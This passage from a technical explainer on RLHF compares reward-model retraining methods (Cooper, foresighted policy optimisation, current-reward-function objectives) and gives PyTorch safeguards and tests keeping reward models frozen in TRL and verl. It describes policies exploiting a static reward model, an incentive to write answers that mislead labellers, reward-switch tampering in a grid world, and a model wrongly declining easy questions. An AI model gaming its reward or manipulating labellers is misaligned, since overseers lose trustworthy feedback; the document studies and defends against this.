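The reward model changes only through the pairwise loss, because the policy's loss treats VerifyRM's scores as constants. The policy can influence the next version of VerifyRM only by writing answers that Math-Verify accepts. VerifyRM scores the whole group before its own update, so the same version scores every answer in a group.

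### What Cooper gained

Hong and colleagues trained two small models for ten passes over 10,000 problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and the average over five maths benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5 1.5B: MATH500 | Qwen2.5 1.5B: average | Llama 3.2 1B: MATH500 | Llama 3.2 1B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.63 | 54.6 | 29.58 | 38.5 |
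| Math-Verify | 57.55 | 57.5 | 34.20 | 42.2 |
| VerifyRM, never updated | 29.70 | 29.2 | 20.70 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.05 | 58.0 | 34.88 | 42.7 |

These averages come from the five individual scores. For Qwen with the static reward model, the paper prints an average of 38.91, which does not match the scores in that row.

With the static reward model, Qwen's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120. The average training reward jumped to nearly 1 at the same time, so the policy had found wrong answers that VerifyRM scored as correct. Accuracy apparently kept falling, since it ended at 29.70%. With Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

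So updating the reward model prevented a severe collapse, but it did not raise the policy's score much above the alternatives. The static run reached about 58% on MATH500 before it collapsed, and stopping it there would have given roughly the same score as Cooper. Cooper's lead over Math-Verify on that test is half a percentage point, or 2.5 problems out of 500, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

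It is also unclear why the updates work. Cooper doesn't train on the wrong answers that fooled VerifyRM, although they would be the most obvious negative examples. This is probably because Math-Verify can't identify them reliably, since 28% of the solutions it rejected in the labelled set were correct. The same weakness affects Cooper's check on its negative examples, because a rewritten answer that is still correct can pass as wrong if its format is unusual.

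VerifyRM could also lower its loss by learning to recognise the policy's style instead of checking whether answers are correct, because the current policy writes every positive example and the assistant writes every negative one. Its accuracy on VerifyBench stayed near 89.7% throughout training, which suggests that it did not lose its general ability to check answers. But VerifyBench is a fixed set, so it doesn't measure how well VerifyRM judged the policy's latest mistakes. A run that updated VerifyRM on pairs collected before training would have shown whether fresh answers mattered.

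### A gradient term for the next reward model

Cooper's policy update treats the current reward model as fixed, even though the policy's answers will help train the next one. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that this leaves out part of the gradient. They model retraining as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds as well as it can. Here the policy moves first, and the reward model responds by fitting labels for the policy's answers.

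In the simplest version, a labeller gives each answer $y$ a number $U(x,y)$, and the reward model minimises its average squared error:

$$L(\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(x,y;\psi)\big] + \Omega(\psi), \qquad \ell = \tfrac12\big(r_\psi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here $\theta$ and $\psi$ are again the weights of the policy and the reward model, and $\Omega$ is a penalty such as weight decay. Let $\psi^*(\theta)$ be the weights that minimise $L$, and let $J(\theta,\psi)$ be the policy's usual objective, the expected score minus the KL penalty. If the policy's objective takes retraining into account, it becomes $F(\theta) = J(\theta,\psi^*(\theta))$. By the chain rule,

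$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\psi}\,\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, describes how changing the policy would change the retrained reward model and therefore its scores.

To find $d\psi^*/d\theta$, note that the slope of $L$ with respect to $\psi$ is zero at its minimum, whatever $\theta$ is. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\theta$ gives

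$$H\,\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{\psi\theta}L = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\psi\theta}L$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $\psi$. The score-function identity turns the mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\psi\theta}L$ into an average over the policy's answers. Both terms then have the form of a policy gradient, and together they are equivalent to training on an adjusted reward:

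$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\psi^*}(x,y) - \bar g^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\psi \ell(x,y;\psi^*), \qquad \bar g = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\psi r_{\psi^*}(x,y)\big]$$

The correction is one number per answer, so a program can detach it like any other reward. The policy's loss still sends no gradient to the reward model.

For example, suppose a reward model has a single weight $\psi$, which is its score for both the good answer $a$, with label 1, and the bad answer $b$, with label 0. If the policy writes $a$ 20% of the time, retraining sets $\psi$ to the average label, 0.2. Both answers now score the same, so the ordinary gradient doesn't favour either. Here $\bar g$ and $H$ are both 1, and the correction is $-(\psi - U)$, which is $+0.8$ for $a$ and $-0.2$ for $b$. Adding it to the scores gives adjusted rewards of 1 and 0, the same as the labels.

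If the reward model instead has a separate weight for each answer, retraining sets the score of $a$ to 1 and the score of $b$ to 0, no matter how often the policy writes each answer. The correction is then zero, so the ordinary gradient is enough.

More generally, suppose the reward model can add a constant to all its scores and $\Omega$ does not penalise that constant. Minimising the squared error then makes the average score equal the average label, so

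$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[U(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With complete foresight, training the policy against the retrained reward model amounts to training it on the labels themselves.

### Whether leaving the term out causes collapse

Gauthier and colleagues define alignment collapse as the failure of ordinary iterative training to reach the solution that maximises $F$. They claim this happens because ordinary training omits the steering term. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining has lowered those scores, the policy has moved on to other overrated answers. They also say that the new data reinforces the reward model's errors. It is less clear how this would happen if the labels are honest, since an honest label lowers an inflated score.

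The first toy experiment replaces text with a list of 50 numbers. Only three can raise quality, which peaks at 10 when all three equal 2 and the other 47 are zero. The reward model is linear, so it can't represent a peak, and it trains only on the latest output. With ordinary training, the policy increasingly used the other 47 numbers, and the true quality of its output fell. With the correction, the policy ended close to the ideal.

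The correction in this experiment is a simplified one. Gauthier and colleagues replace $H$ with the identity matrix and $\bar g$ with the answer's own gradient, which gives

$$-\big(r_\psi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\psi r_\psi(x,y)\rVert^2$$

They call the resulting method foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). Because the correction contains $U$, the FPO policy has access to the true quality and the ordinary policy does not. The correction has a weight of 0.1, and the squared gradient norm at the ideal output is 12, so the score plus the correction there is

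$$r - 1.2\,(r-U) = 1.2\,U - 0.2\,r$$

Near the ideal, training gives most of the weight to true quality and a small negative weight to the reward model's score. The resulting policy would probably do at least as well as one trained on the score alone.

A second experiment used a small neural network with two layers of 32 units as the reward model and retrained it on the latest 50 outputs. The ordinary policy again moved towards the best output and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. Gauthier and colleagues then varied the ordinary method. Widening the reward model's layers to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Keeping the 32-unit layers but training on every output since the start also let the policy approach the best output, though increasing the number of stored outputs from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

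None of these ordinary runs used the steering term, so leaving it out is not enough to cause collapse. Collapse also seems to require a reward model that is too small or has too little data, which fits the single-weight example. Wolf and colleagues' results agree. They trained policies with ordinary PPO, found that over-optimisation usually fell over the rounds, and got the best results when they kept all the comparisons.

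The mathematics also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. The researchers checked this assumption for the neural network at 81 points during training, and it failed at all of them. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one using $H^{-1}$, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956.

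### The test on a 1-billion-parameter language model

For text, Gauthier and colleagues extend FPO to pairwise comparisons. The correction then depends on how far the reward model's confidence in one answer over another exceeds the labeller's. If the reward model gives the new answer a 90% chance of being preferred and the labeller gives it 60%, the reward model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

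The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a LoRA adapter, and training ran for 500 prompts. For each prompt, the policy generated eight short answers, the program chose the one with the highest sum of score and correction, and the policy trained to imitate it. This best-of-8 selection replaces the policy gradient that the theory describes. Training updated only the final layer of the reward model and left its backbone frozen. That makes the convexity assumption more plausible, because the pairwise loss is convex for a single linear layer, but it also limits what the reward model can learn from new data.

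One version of FPO looked up the labeller's preferences when choosing among the eight answers. A lookahead version avoided this by comparing the two latest versions of the reward model. The idea is that a small training step on one answer changes its score by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(r_\psi-U\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\psi r_\psi\rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The observed change in score therefore gives an estimate of the correction without using $U$. On the final lookahead run, the estimate had the correct sign about 93% of the time.

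After training, Qwen3.5-9B compared the models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | First method won | Second method won | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the labeller's preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
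| FPO with the labeller's preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result has the same problem as the toy experiments. FPO could use the labeller's opinion of all eight candidates, whereas ordinary training used labels only to update the reward model. A fairer comparison would also let ordinary training use those opinions to choose among the candidates.

The lookahead result is fairer but much weaker. Counting ties as half a win reduces the win rate to 52.5%. The reported $p$-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. The experiment also used only one training seed and one judge model.

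The labeller was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the policy's starting model, and it preferred answers to which it assigned higher probability. A correction based on those preferences may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty would, since the policy's loss had no such penalty. The paper doesn't compare the trained models with the starting model on TruthfulQA, so it can't show that ordinary training had made the answers worse.

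The judge's instructions to punish confident false statements may also have favoured caution. The version with the labeller's preferences sometimes declined to answer easy questions. For example, when asked to complete the name of a Gulf state beginning with "United", it responded that it had no information about such a country.

### When the retraining labels are wrong

The theory defines $U$ as the answer's true usefulness, but in practice the reward model learns from whatever label the answer receives. Suppose an answer is worth 2 but currently scores 5, and the gradient norm is 1. With an accurate label of 2, the correction is $-(5-2) = -3$, which discourages the answer. If the answer misleads the labeller into giving it 8, the correction is $-(5-8) = +3$, which encourages the policy to write answers that mislead the labeller.

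With a weight of 1 on the correction, the policy receives 2 for the answer in the first case and 8 in the second. This follows from the earlier result that complete foresight means training on the labels. The lookahead version has the same weakness, because a corrupted label raises the score at the next update and the program treats the rise as a sign of quality.

Labellers can reward the wrong behaviour without any deliberate deception by the policy. In OpenAI's 2019 project, they seem to have rewarded copied sentences because copying was quick to check. Ordinary retraining also passes such mistakes on to the policy, but only after the reward model has learned them. Foresighted optimisation adds an incentive for the policy to cause them before then.

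### Optimising the current reward function

The opposite advice comes from work on reward tampering, in which an agent gains reward by interfering with the process that computes it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) count changing the program that calculates the reward and influencing the feedback that trains it as tampering. They treat exploiting errors in a fixed reward function as a separate problem.

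The main example is a grid containing rocks, diamonds, a user and switches that control the reward for each object. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. It changes to the correct one if the agent passes the user. A standard agent with enough skill will set the switches so that both objects give reward, then collect both.

To remove this incentive, Everitt and colleagues recommend judging the future by the reward function in force when the agent chooses its action. If $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\psi_t$ the reward function's parameters at that time, and $k$ the time of the choice, the two objectives are

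$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\psi_t), \qquad \text{current reward function: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\psi_k)$$

Under the second objective, flipping a switch does not raise the value of any of the agent's plans, but the agent could still have a reason to protect its reward function. If it takes into account that an updated reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function will guide all its later actions, it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

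Between retrainings, ordinary RLHF resembles this last agent. It scores every answer with the current reward model, and its gradient doesn't account for later versions. FPO's steering term restores the dependence on later versions. Everitt and colleagues trace the incentive to tamper to a path that runs from the agent's action, through the future reward function, to the reward, and the steering term is the derivative along the same kind of path.

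The comparison is limited because their agents plan over many steps in an environment, while an RLHF policy usually writes one answer at a time. Their results also concern what an agent's objective encourages, but a policy could still come to write answers that mislead labellers over several rounds of retraining, simply because those answers score well once the reward model has learned from the labels.

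### When the two pieces of advice conflict

Optimising the current reward function relies on the current scores being right, while foresight relies on the next labels being right. In the table, the answer's true value is 2, and the gradient norm and the weight on the correction are both 1.

| Current score | Next label | Correction | Value to the policy without foresight | Value to the policy with foresight |
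|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | +6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | +3 | 5 | 8 |

The advice does not conflict when the score and the label agree. Foresight helps when the reward model is wrong and the label is accurate, the case Gauthier and colleagues study. It does harm when the policy can influence the label. In the last row, both methods overvalue the answer, but foresight overvalues it more.

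Everitt and colleagues also discuss ways for an agent to plan for updates without being able to steer them. One is to use the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had been acting instead. In RLHF, a simple version would train the reward model only on answers from such a policy. The policy in training could not then affect the reward model, but it would soon write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and distribution shift would return.

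A more practical compromise is to label the policy's own answers using a source that the policy can't influence. Cooper comes close, because it checks answers against known solutions. Its check is imperfect, since 15 of the 360 solutions that Math-Verify accepted in the labelled set were wrong. Adding a steering term to Cooper could push the policy towards wrong solutions that the check accepts.

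Another option is to check new data before training on it, as Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) do in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When the agent receives a surprising reward, their program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. Frozen versions of the agent's current reward and value models then score both copies, and the program keeps the experience only if training on it does not lower the score.

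In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained with this method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to exploit faulty rewards. In one grid, a faulty tile gave 5 points each time the agent pressed it, and the ordinary agent kept pressing it while moving a box the wrong way.

The filter works only if the current models evaluate answers accurately. Suppose the answer worth 2 has an alternative that scores 4. If the answer's current score is 2, the filter would reject a corrupted label of 8, because learning from it would move the policy from the alternative to an answer that scores 2 points lower. If the answer's current score is 5, the filter would also reject the correct label of 2, because moving to the alternative would look like a loss of one point. The filter would then prevent the reward model's mistake from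 being corrected, much as the cautious agent in the rocks-and-diamonds example avoids the user.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the frozen models estimate an agent's true return to within $\epsilon$, accepting an experience can't make the trained copy worse by more than $2\epsilon$. The method needs initial data free of reward hacking so that these models are accurate at the start. It has not been tested on language models, where training two temporary copies of the policy for every suspicious label would take a lot of compute.

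## How a training library keeps the models apart in code: Hugging Face TRL

The policy's loss must never change the reward model, whether developers freeze that model for a whole run or retrain it between policy updates. Most developers rely on a training library to ensure this. The PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library is a useful example because it holds all four models in one program. Hugging Face based it on *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project with open models and listed more than 20 important coding details.

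### Loading the four models

TRL's trainer takes the policy, reference model, reward model and value model as separate arguments. If the developer leaves out the reference model, the trainer uses a copy of the policy. The developer has to supply the other three, and Hugging Face's documentation doesn't mention any check that the reward and value models are different objects.

TRL's PPO settings include a path for the supervised model and one for the reward model, but none for the value model. A script that uses only these settings therefore has to load the value model from one of those two paths, most likely the reward model's, as OpenAI did. Loading both models from the same path is harmless, because each loading call creates a new set of weights. But loading the model once and writing `value_model = reward_model` is a mistake, because both names then refer to the same weights.

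Both paths default to Pythia-160M, a plain language model with no trained scoring head. Loading it as a reward model adds a randomly initialized head, so if a developer forgets to set the path, training may run but use meaningless rewards. Loading the value and reward models separately would also give them different random heads, so the value model would not start as a copy of the reward model.

TRL's earlier PPO trainer never received the reward model. In Hugging Face's example for that version, the developer's code ran the reward model, extracted each score as an ordinary number and built a new tensor from it. The new tensor had no link to the reward model, so the trainer could not send gradients back to that model. The current design is more convenient, but the separation now depends on code inside the trainer.

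According to Hugging Face's documentation, earlier versions of TRL could let the policy and reference model share some frozen layers. Sharing layers is therefore a problem only if training can update them.

### One training step

The simplified sketch below shows the same kind of step with TRL's default settings. It is not TRL's own code, and it leaves out padding masks and the clipping of value predictions. Functions such as `generate` and `score_answers` are placeholders for code the developer would supply.

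```python
policy    = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(sft_path)
reference = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(sft_path)
reward = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(rm_path, num_labels=1)
value  = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(rm_path, num_labels=1)
# Same path, two calls, two sets of weights.

for model in (reference, reward):
    model.requires_grad_(False)    # no gradients for these weights
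    model.eval()                   # no dropout

optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(     # reward weights are not in the list
    [*policy.parameters(), *value.parameters()], lr=3e-6, weight_decay=0.0)

with torch.no_grad():              # PyTorch records nothing in this block
    answers    = generate(policy, prompts)
    score      = score_answers(reward, prompts, answers)
    old_logp   = logprobs(policy, prompts, answers)
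    ref_logp   = logprobs(reference, prompts, answers)
    old_values = predict(value, prompts, answers)
    rewards    = -0.05 * (old_logp - ref_logp)   # KL penalty on every token
    rewards[rows, last_token] += score           # score on the last token only
    advantages, targets = gae(rewards, old_values, gamma=1.0, lam=0.95)

for _ in range(4):                 # gradients are on from here
    ratio = (logprobs(policy, prompts, answers) - old_logp).exp()
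    policy_loss = torch.max(-ratio * advantages,
                            -ratio.clamp(0.8, 1.2) * advantages).mean()
    value_loss = 0.5 * (predict(value, prompts, answers) - targets).pow(2).mean()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    (policy_loss + 0.1 * value_loss).backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

By the time the program computes a loss, the score exists only as stored numbers within the advantages and the critic's targets.

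Hugging Face describes the forward passes in TRL's answer-writing phase as "no grad". This presumably includes scoring, since the program needs the reward model only in that phase. *Dive into PPO Trainer*, a walkthrough of TRL's older code, also shows the old probabilities and value predictions inside a no-gradient block. verl adapted its advantage calculation, which also runs without gradients, from the one in TRL's PPO trainer.

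Developers can pass the trainer an optimiser or let it build one. The optimiser has to update both the policy and the value model, but the documentation doesn't list which weights the built-in one is given. Developers can inspect the optimiser after creating the trainer, or pass in their own with an explicit list of weights, as in the sketch.

### What each safeguard leaves open

The sketch uses four safeguards, and detaching the score would be a fifth. Each blocks only one route to the reward model.

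| Safeguard | What it does | A failure it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| No-gradient block around scoring | PyTorch records no operations inside the block | Later code scores the answers again outside the block |
| Detaching the score | Cuts one tensor off from the computation graph | The advantages use the detached score, but the critic's targets use the original |
| `requires_grad` set to false | The backward pass computes no gradients for those weights | The value model has its own parameter objects stored in the same memory |
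| Evaluation mode | Switches off dropout | The score is still attached, so gradients flow as usual |
| Explicit optimiser list | The optimiser changes only the weights listed | The reward and value models are one object, so listing the value model's weights includes the reward model's |

The shared-memory failure is the hardest to spot. A developer might copy the reward model's scoring head into the value model like this:

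```python
value.score.weight = torch.nn.Parameter(reward.score.weight.data)
```

PyTorch now has two parameter objects, each with its own gradient setting, but both refer to the same numbers in memory. Freezing the reward model's parameter leaves the value model's trainable, so when the optimiser updates the value model, it also overwrites the reward model's head. A search of the optimiser won't find the reward model's parameter, because the optimiser holds the value model's parameter object instead. Adding `.clone()` after `.data` fixes the fault.

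If the reward and value models are the same object, freezing the reward model keeps its weights from changing but also stops the value model from learning. The value loss would stop improving, and an engineer might waste time adjusting the learning rate.

Using several safeguards adds almost no overhead, but one can hide the failure of another. For example, if the reward weights are frozen, a gradient check passes even if someone has deleted the no-gradient block. To test the block, a developer can make the reward weights trainable for one backward pass and confirm that they still receive no gradient.

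### Dropout and weight decay

Some faults change the reward model's scores even when no gradient reaches it. Dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting, randomly sets some of a network's units to zero during training and scales up the rest to compensate. If dropout stays on during scoring, the same answer gets a different score each time, although the weights never change.

Suppose a reward model adds up ten equal contributions of 0.1 for a good answer and ten of 0.09 for a slightly worse one, so the scores should be 1.0 and 0.9. If each contribution is dropped 10% of the time, the good answer's score varies with a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the worse answer would score higher in about one comparison in five.

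Huang and colleagues switch dropout off in all their training. With dropout on, the policy's probabilities would change from one pass to the next, so the KL penalty would be unreliable and PPO's ratios would no longer start at 1. Ziegler and colleagues also trained their reward model and policy without dropout in 2019.

Evaluation mode turns dropout off, but a later call to `train()` turns it back on. A function in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.training._model_util* prevents this by setting the rate of every standard dropout layer to zero, but it misses dropout applied through a direct function call. Evaluation mode usually turns that dropout off, so it makes sense to use both.

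Weight decay causes the opposite problem, because it can change weights that have a gradient of zero. AdamW updates each weight $w$ as follows:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta d)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ is the weight decay, $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the gradient has always been zero, the last term is zero, but the weight still shrinks.

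PyTorch's optimisers skip a weight that has no stored gradient, but they still process one whose stored gradient is zero. The reward model's weights can have stored zeros if the same program trained the model earlier and reset its gradients to zero instead of deleting them. If the program also kept the same optimiser, the running averages from that earlier training would keep moving the weights for a while.

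TRL's PPO settings use zero weight decay by default, so decay doesn't shrink weights wrongly left in the optimiser. With a decay of 0.1 and TRL's learning rate of 0.000003 held constant, those weights would shrink by about 0.3% over 10,000 steps. If only the scoring head were affected, a score of 6.84 would fall to about 6.82.

### Five tests for separation

The tests below check the reward model before and after training on one batch. The fixed answers should include good and bad responses to the same prompts.

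```python
def storage(model):
    return {p.untyped_storage().data_ptr() for p in model.parameters()}

def weight_hash(model):            # a fingerprint of every stored weight
    h = hashlib.sha256()
    for name, w in sorted(model.state_dict().items()):
        h.update(name.encode())
        h.update(w.cpu().contiguous().flatten().view(torch.uint8).numpy())
    return h.hexdigest()

# Storage: no memory shared with a model in training
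assert storage(reward).isdisjoint(storage(policy) | storage(value))

# Optimiser: no reward parameter in it
held = {id(p) for group in optimizer.param_groups for p in group["params"]}
assert held.isdisjoint({id(p) for p in reward.parameters()})

hash_before   = weight_hash(reward)
scores_before = score_answers(reward, fixed_prompts, fixed_answers)
train_on_one_batch()               # all four updates

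# Gradient: none stored, not even zeros
assert all(p.grad is None for p in reward.parameters())

# Hash: every weight exactly as it was
assert weight_hash(reward) == hash_before

# Scores: the same answers get the same scores
scores_after = score_answers(reward, fixed_prompts, fixed_answers)
torch.testing.assert_close(scores_after, scores_before, rtol=0, atol=tolerance)
```

The gradient test checks that the gradient is missing, which is stricter than checking that it is zero. In the worked example, the reward model's gradient was exactly zero on the first update because the loss was centred, even though the path was open. PyTorch would have stored those zeros, so this test would have found the path on that update. Some trainers clear the gradients after every step, so the test must then run immediately after the backward pass.

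Each test covers different faults, as the table shows.

| Fault | Storage | Optimiser | Gradient | Hash | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score attached, with trainable reward weights in the optimiser | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails in time |
| One trainable object as both reward and value model | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails in time |
| Two parameter objects in the same memory | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails in time |
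| Weight decay on stored zero gradients | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails in time | Fails in time |
| Dropout on during scoring | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Sign of the reward reversed after scoring | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The score test has to use the trainer's own scoring code without changing the model's mode. Calling `eval()` first would turn off the dropout the test is supposed to detect. In a setup like Hydra-RLHF's, the test can also reveal an adapter left on by mistake, an error that doesn't change any stored weight.

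The storage and optimiser tests take very little time and can run at the start of every job. Hashing the 14 gigabytes of a 7-billion-parameter reward model at 500 megabytes a second would take about 28 seconds, which is too slow for every update but reasonable at each checkpoint. In a system that retrains its reward model on purpose, such as Cooper, the hash should change only during the reward model's own update.

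### How much difference to allow

The hashes should match exactly, because a frozen weight should not change by even one bit. But the optimiser can be changing weights even when the hash stays the same. Some programs run the model on weights rounded to bfloat16 and keep a 32-bit copy of each weight for the optimiser to update. In the weight-decay example, the 32-bit copies would start to shrink at once, but none of the rounded weights would change for about 6,500 steps. The program should therefore hash the 32-bit copies where they exist.

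Scores are harder to compare, since they can differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In bfloat16, for example, adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, but adding the two small numbers first and then adding 1 gives about 1.008. A different batch size or amount of padding can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers.

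The two scores in Hugging Face's sample log, 3.921875 and 6.84375, are exact bfloat16 values. Near 6.84, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.03 apart, so a single rounding difference can move a score by that much. A test with a tolerance of 0.001 could fail because of rounding alone, and one with a tolerance of 0.1 could miss the early stages of a leak.

Measuring the normal variation gives a better tolerance. Before training, the developer scores the fixed answers several times in different batches and sets the tolerance slightly above the largest difference. The tolerance can be much tighter if the batch, padding and hardware stay the same and scoring uses 32-bit precision. The developer should look at the individual differences before accepting the tolerance, because if dropout was left on, its effect would look like normal variation and make the tolerance too wide to detect it.

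Averaging the scores can reveal a drift too small to see in any one answer. If rounding moves each score by about 0.01 in a random direction, the average over 200 answers would typically move by only 0.0007, so a shift of 0.005 would stand out. But a leak through the critic's loss can leave the average almost unchanged, so the test should also track the average gap between the scores of good and bad answers.

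### When the weights are right but the reward is wrong

Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that none of the five tests would have found. A change to OpenAI's code in 2019 flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people liked least. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, which is easy to notice, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty.

The paper doesn't give the faulty formula, but the outcome makes sense if one error reversed the whole reward and the other reversed the penalty inside it. With $r$ as the score and $k$ as the log-probability gap between the policy and the reference model, the intended reward and the two faulty versions are

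$$\underbrace{r-\beta k}_{\text{intended}}, \qquad \underbrace{-(r-\beta k) = -r+\beta k}_{\text{whole reward reversed}}, \qquad \underbrace{-(r+\beta k) = -r-\beta k}_{\text{penalty reversed as well}}$$

Reversing only the sign of the whole reward would have rewarded the policy for moving away from natural language. But the penalty's own sign was reversed too, so the two errors cancelled out and the penalty still worked as intended. The score was reversed only once, so the policy learned to write fluent text that people would rate badly. OpenAI had told its labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

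All five tests would pass in such a run because the reward model is working correctly. The error comes later, when the program turns the score into a reward. Developers therefore also need to test the number that enters the advantage calculation:

- **Ranking:** On held-out pairs of answers, the reward should favour the one people preferred about as often as it did when the reward model finished training. If that was 70% of the time, a reversed score would be right only 30% of the time, and an untrained scoring head about half the time. With 200 pairs, chance alone would usually move the result by only about 3 percentage points.
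- **Arithmetic:** With a score of 1 and a KL penalty of 0.03, the total should be 0.97. The 2019 bug would give −1.03. Reversing only the penalty would give 1.03, which can happen if a program stores the penalty as a negative number and then subtracts it.
- **Direction of learning:** After one small update on a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, with the KL penalty off, the good answer should have become more likely relative to the bad one. This test covers the whole path from the score to the policy's weights, including the sign of the loss.

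A program can also read the reward model's score at the wrong token. A reward model can produce a number at every token, but only the one at the end of the answer counts. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a summary scores 0.65 at its end-of-text token, 0.24 at the token before and −1.83 at the one before that. Their code finds the end by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one place. Many developers also use the end-of-text token for padding, in which case the same code would find that token first, step back and return 0.24. The fixed-score test would still pass, because the code would return the same wrong score every time.

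Lambert's list of silent errors includes a related bug: placing the score at the last position in a padded row instead of at the last token the policy wrote. The score may then fall on padding that the loss ignores, so the policy learns only from the KL penalty. A test with answers of different lengths would reveal the bug.

Hugging Face's older example takes the reward from the second entry in a classifier's output. If a different classifier listed its labels in the opposite order, the same code would reward the opposite quality. The ranking test would detect this before training began.

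Automatic tests can't anticipate every mistake, so someone should also read the policy's answers during training. TRL prints sample answers with their scores for this purpose. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting labellers halt the training run if they saw answers that revealed a mistake, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line.

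## Keeping checkpoints and processes apart in distributed training

TRL's PPO trainer runs all four models in one program. Larger runs spread them over many GPUs, often with separate processes for each model. Separate processes make accidental gradient leaks much less likely, but the software has to find the right weights on disk, copy some of them between processes, and track which reward model produced each score. A mistake in any of these steps can change the reward even when no gradient reaches the reward model.

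### Where each model runs

In verl, one controlling process runs the algorithm and sends instructions to groups of workers. According to the version 0.7 release announcement, each group handles a role such as policy, critic or reward, and developers assign the group to a pool of GPUs. Roles that share GPUs can still have separate weights.

| Model | Where it runs in verl | What other processes receive from it |
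|---|---|---|
| Policy, training copy | Training workers | Updated weights |
| Policy, generation copy | Text-generation engine | Answers |
| Reference model | Usually alongside the policy's training copy | Token probabilities |
| Value model | Its own training workers | Predicted rewards |
| Reward model | A separate server | Scores |

nano-verl's *HybridFlow Programming Guide*, a copy of older verl documentation, explains why some roles sit together. The policy's two copies share GPUs so that weights can pass between them quickly. The reference model joins them so that LoRA runs can reuse the policy's backbone for it.

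The policy needs two copies because one engine trains it and another, such as vLLM, generates the answers. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* describes how the trainer sends new weights to the generation engine during reinforcement learning. Without this step, the generation engine would keep using its old weights. Despite its name, verl's checkpoint engine transfers live weights instead of saving them to disk. It sends each weight's name along with its values.

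Only the policy's weights need to be sent to the generation engine. NVIDIA's *Checkpoint Engine Design* describes giving the sending functions only to policy workers, a useful precaution that prevents value workers from sending the critic's weights by mistake. verl can also send only the weights that changed. In that case, each generation worker verifies a checksum before overwriting anything, according to verl's *Delta Weight Sync*.

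OpenRLHF, another open training library, can either give each model its own GPUs or run all the models in turn on the same GPUs. OpenRLHF's *Architecture Foundation* recommends sharing GPUs for most workloads. Generating answers takes about 80% of the running time, so GPUs reserved for training would be idle for most of it.

OpenRLHF can also generate and train at the same time. In its fastest mode, the generation engine pauses partway through an answer, loads the new policy weights and continues, so one answer may come from two versions of the policy. A program can partly correct for this by comparing the probabilities that the trainer and the engine gave each token. If the engine gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the trainer gives it 0.6, the ratio is 6. By default, one of the methods in OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* ignores any token whose ratio is above 5 or below 0.5. Scores from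 two reward models can't be corrected this way because they have no such ratio.

### How a reward service returns a plain number

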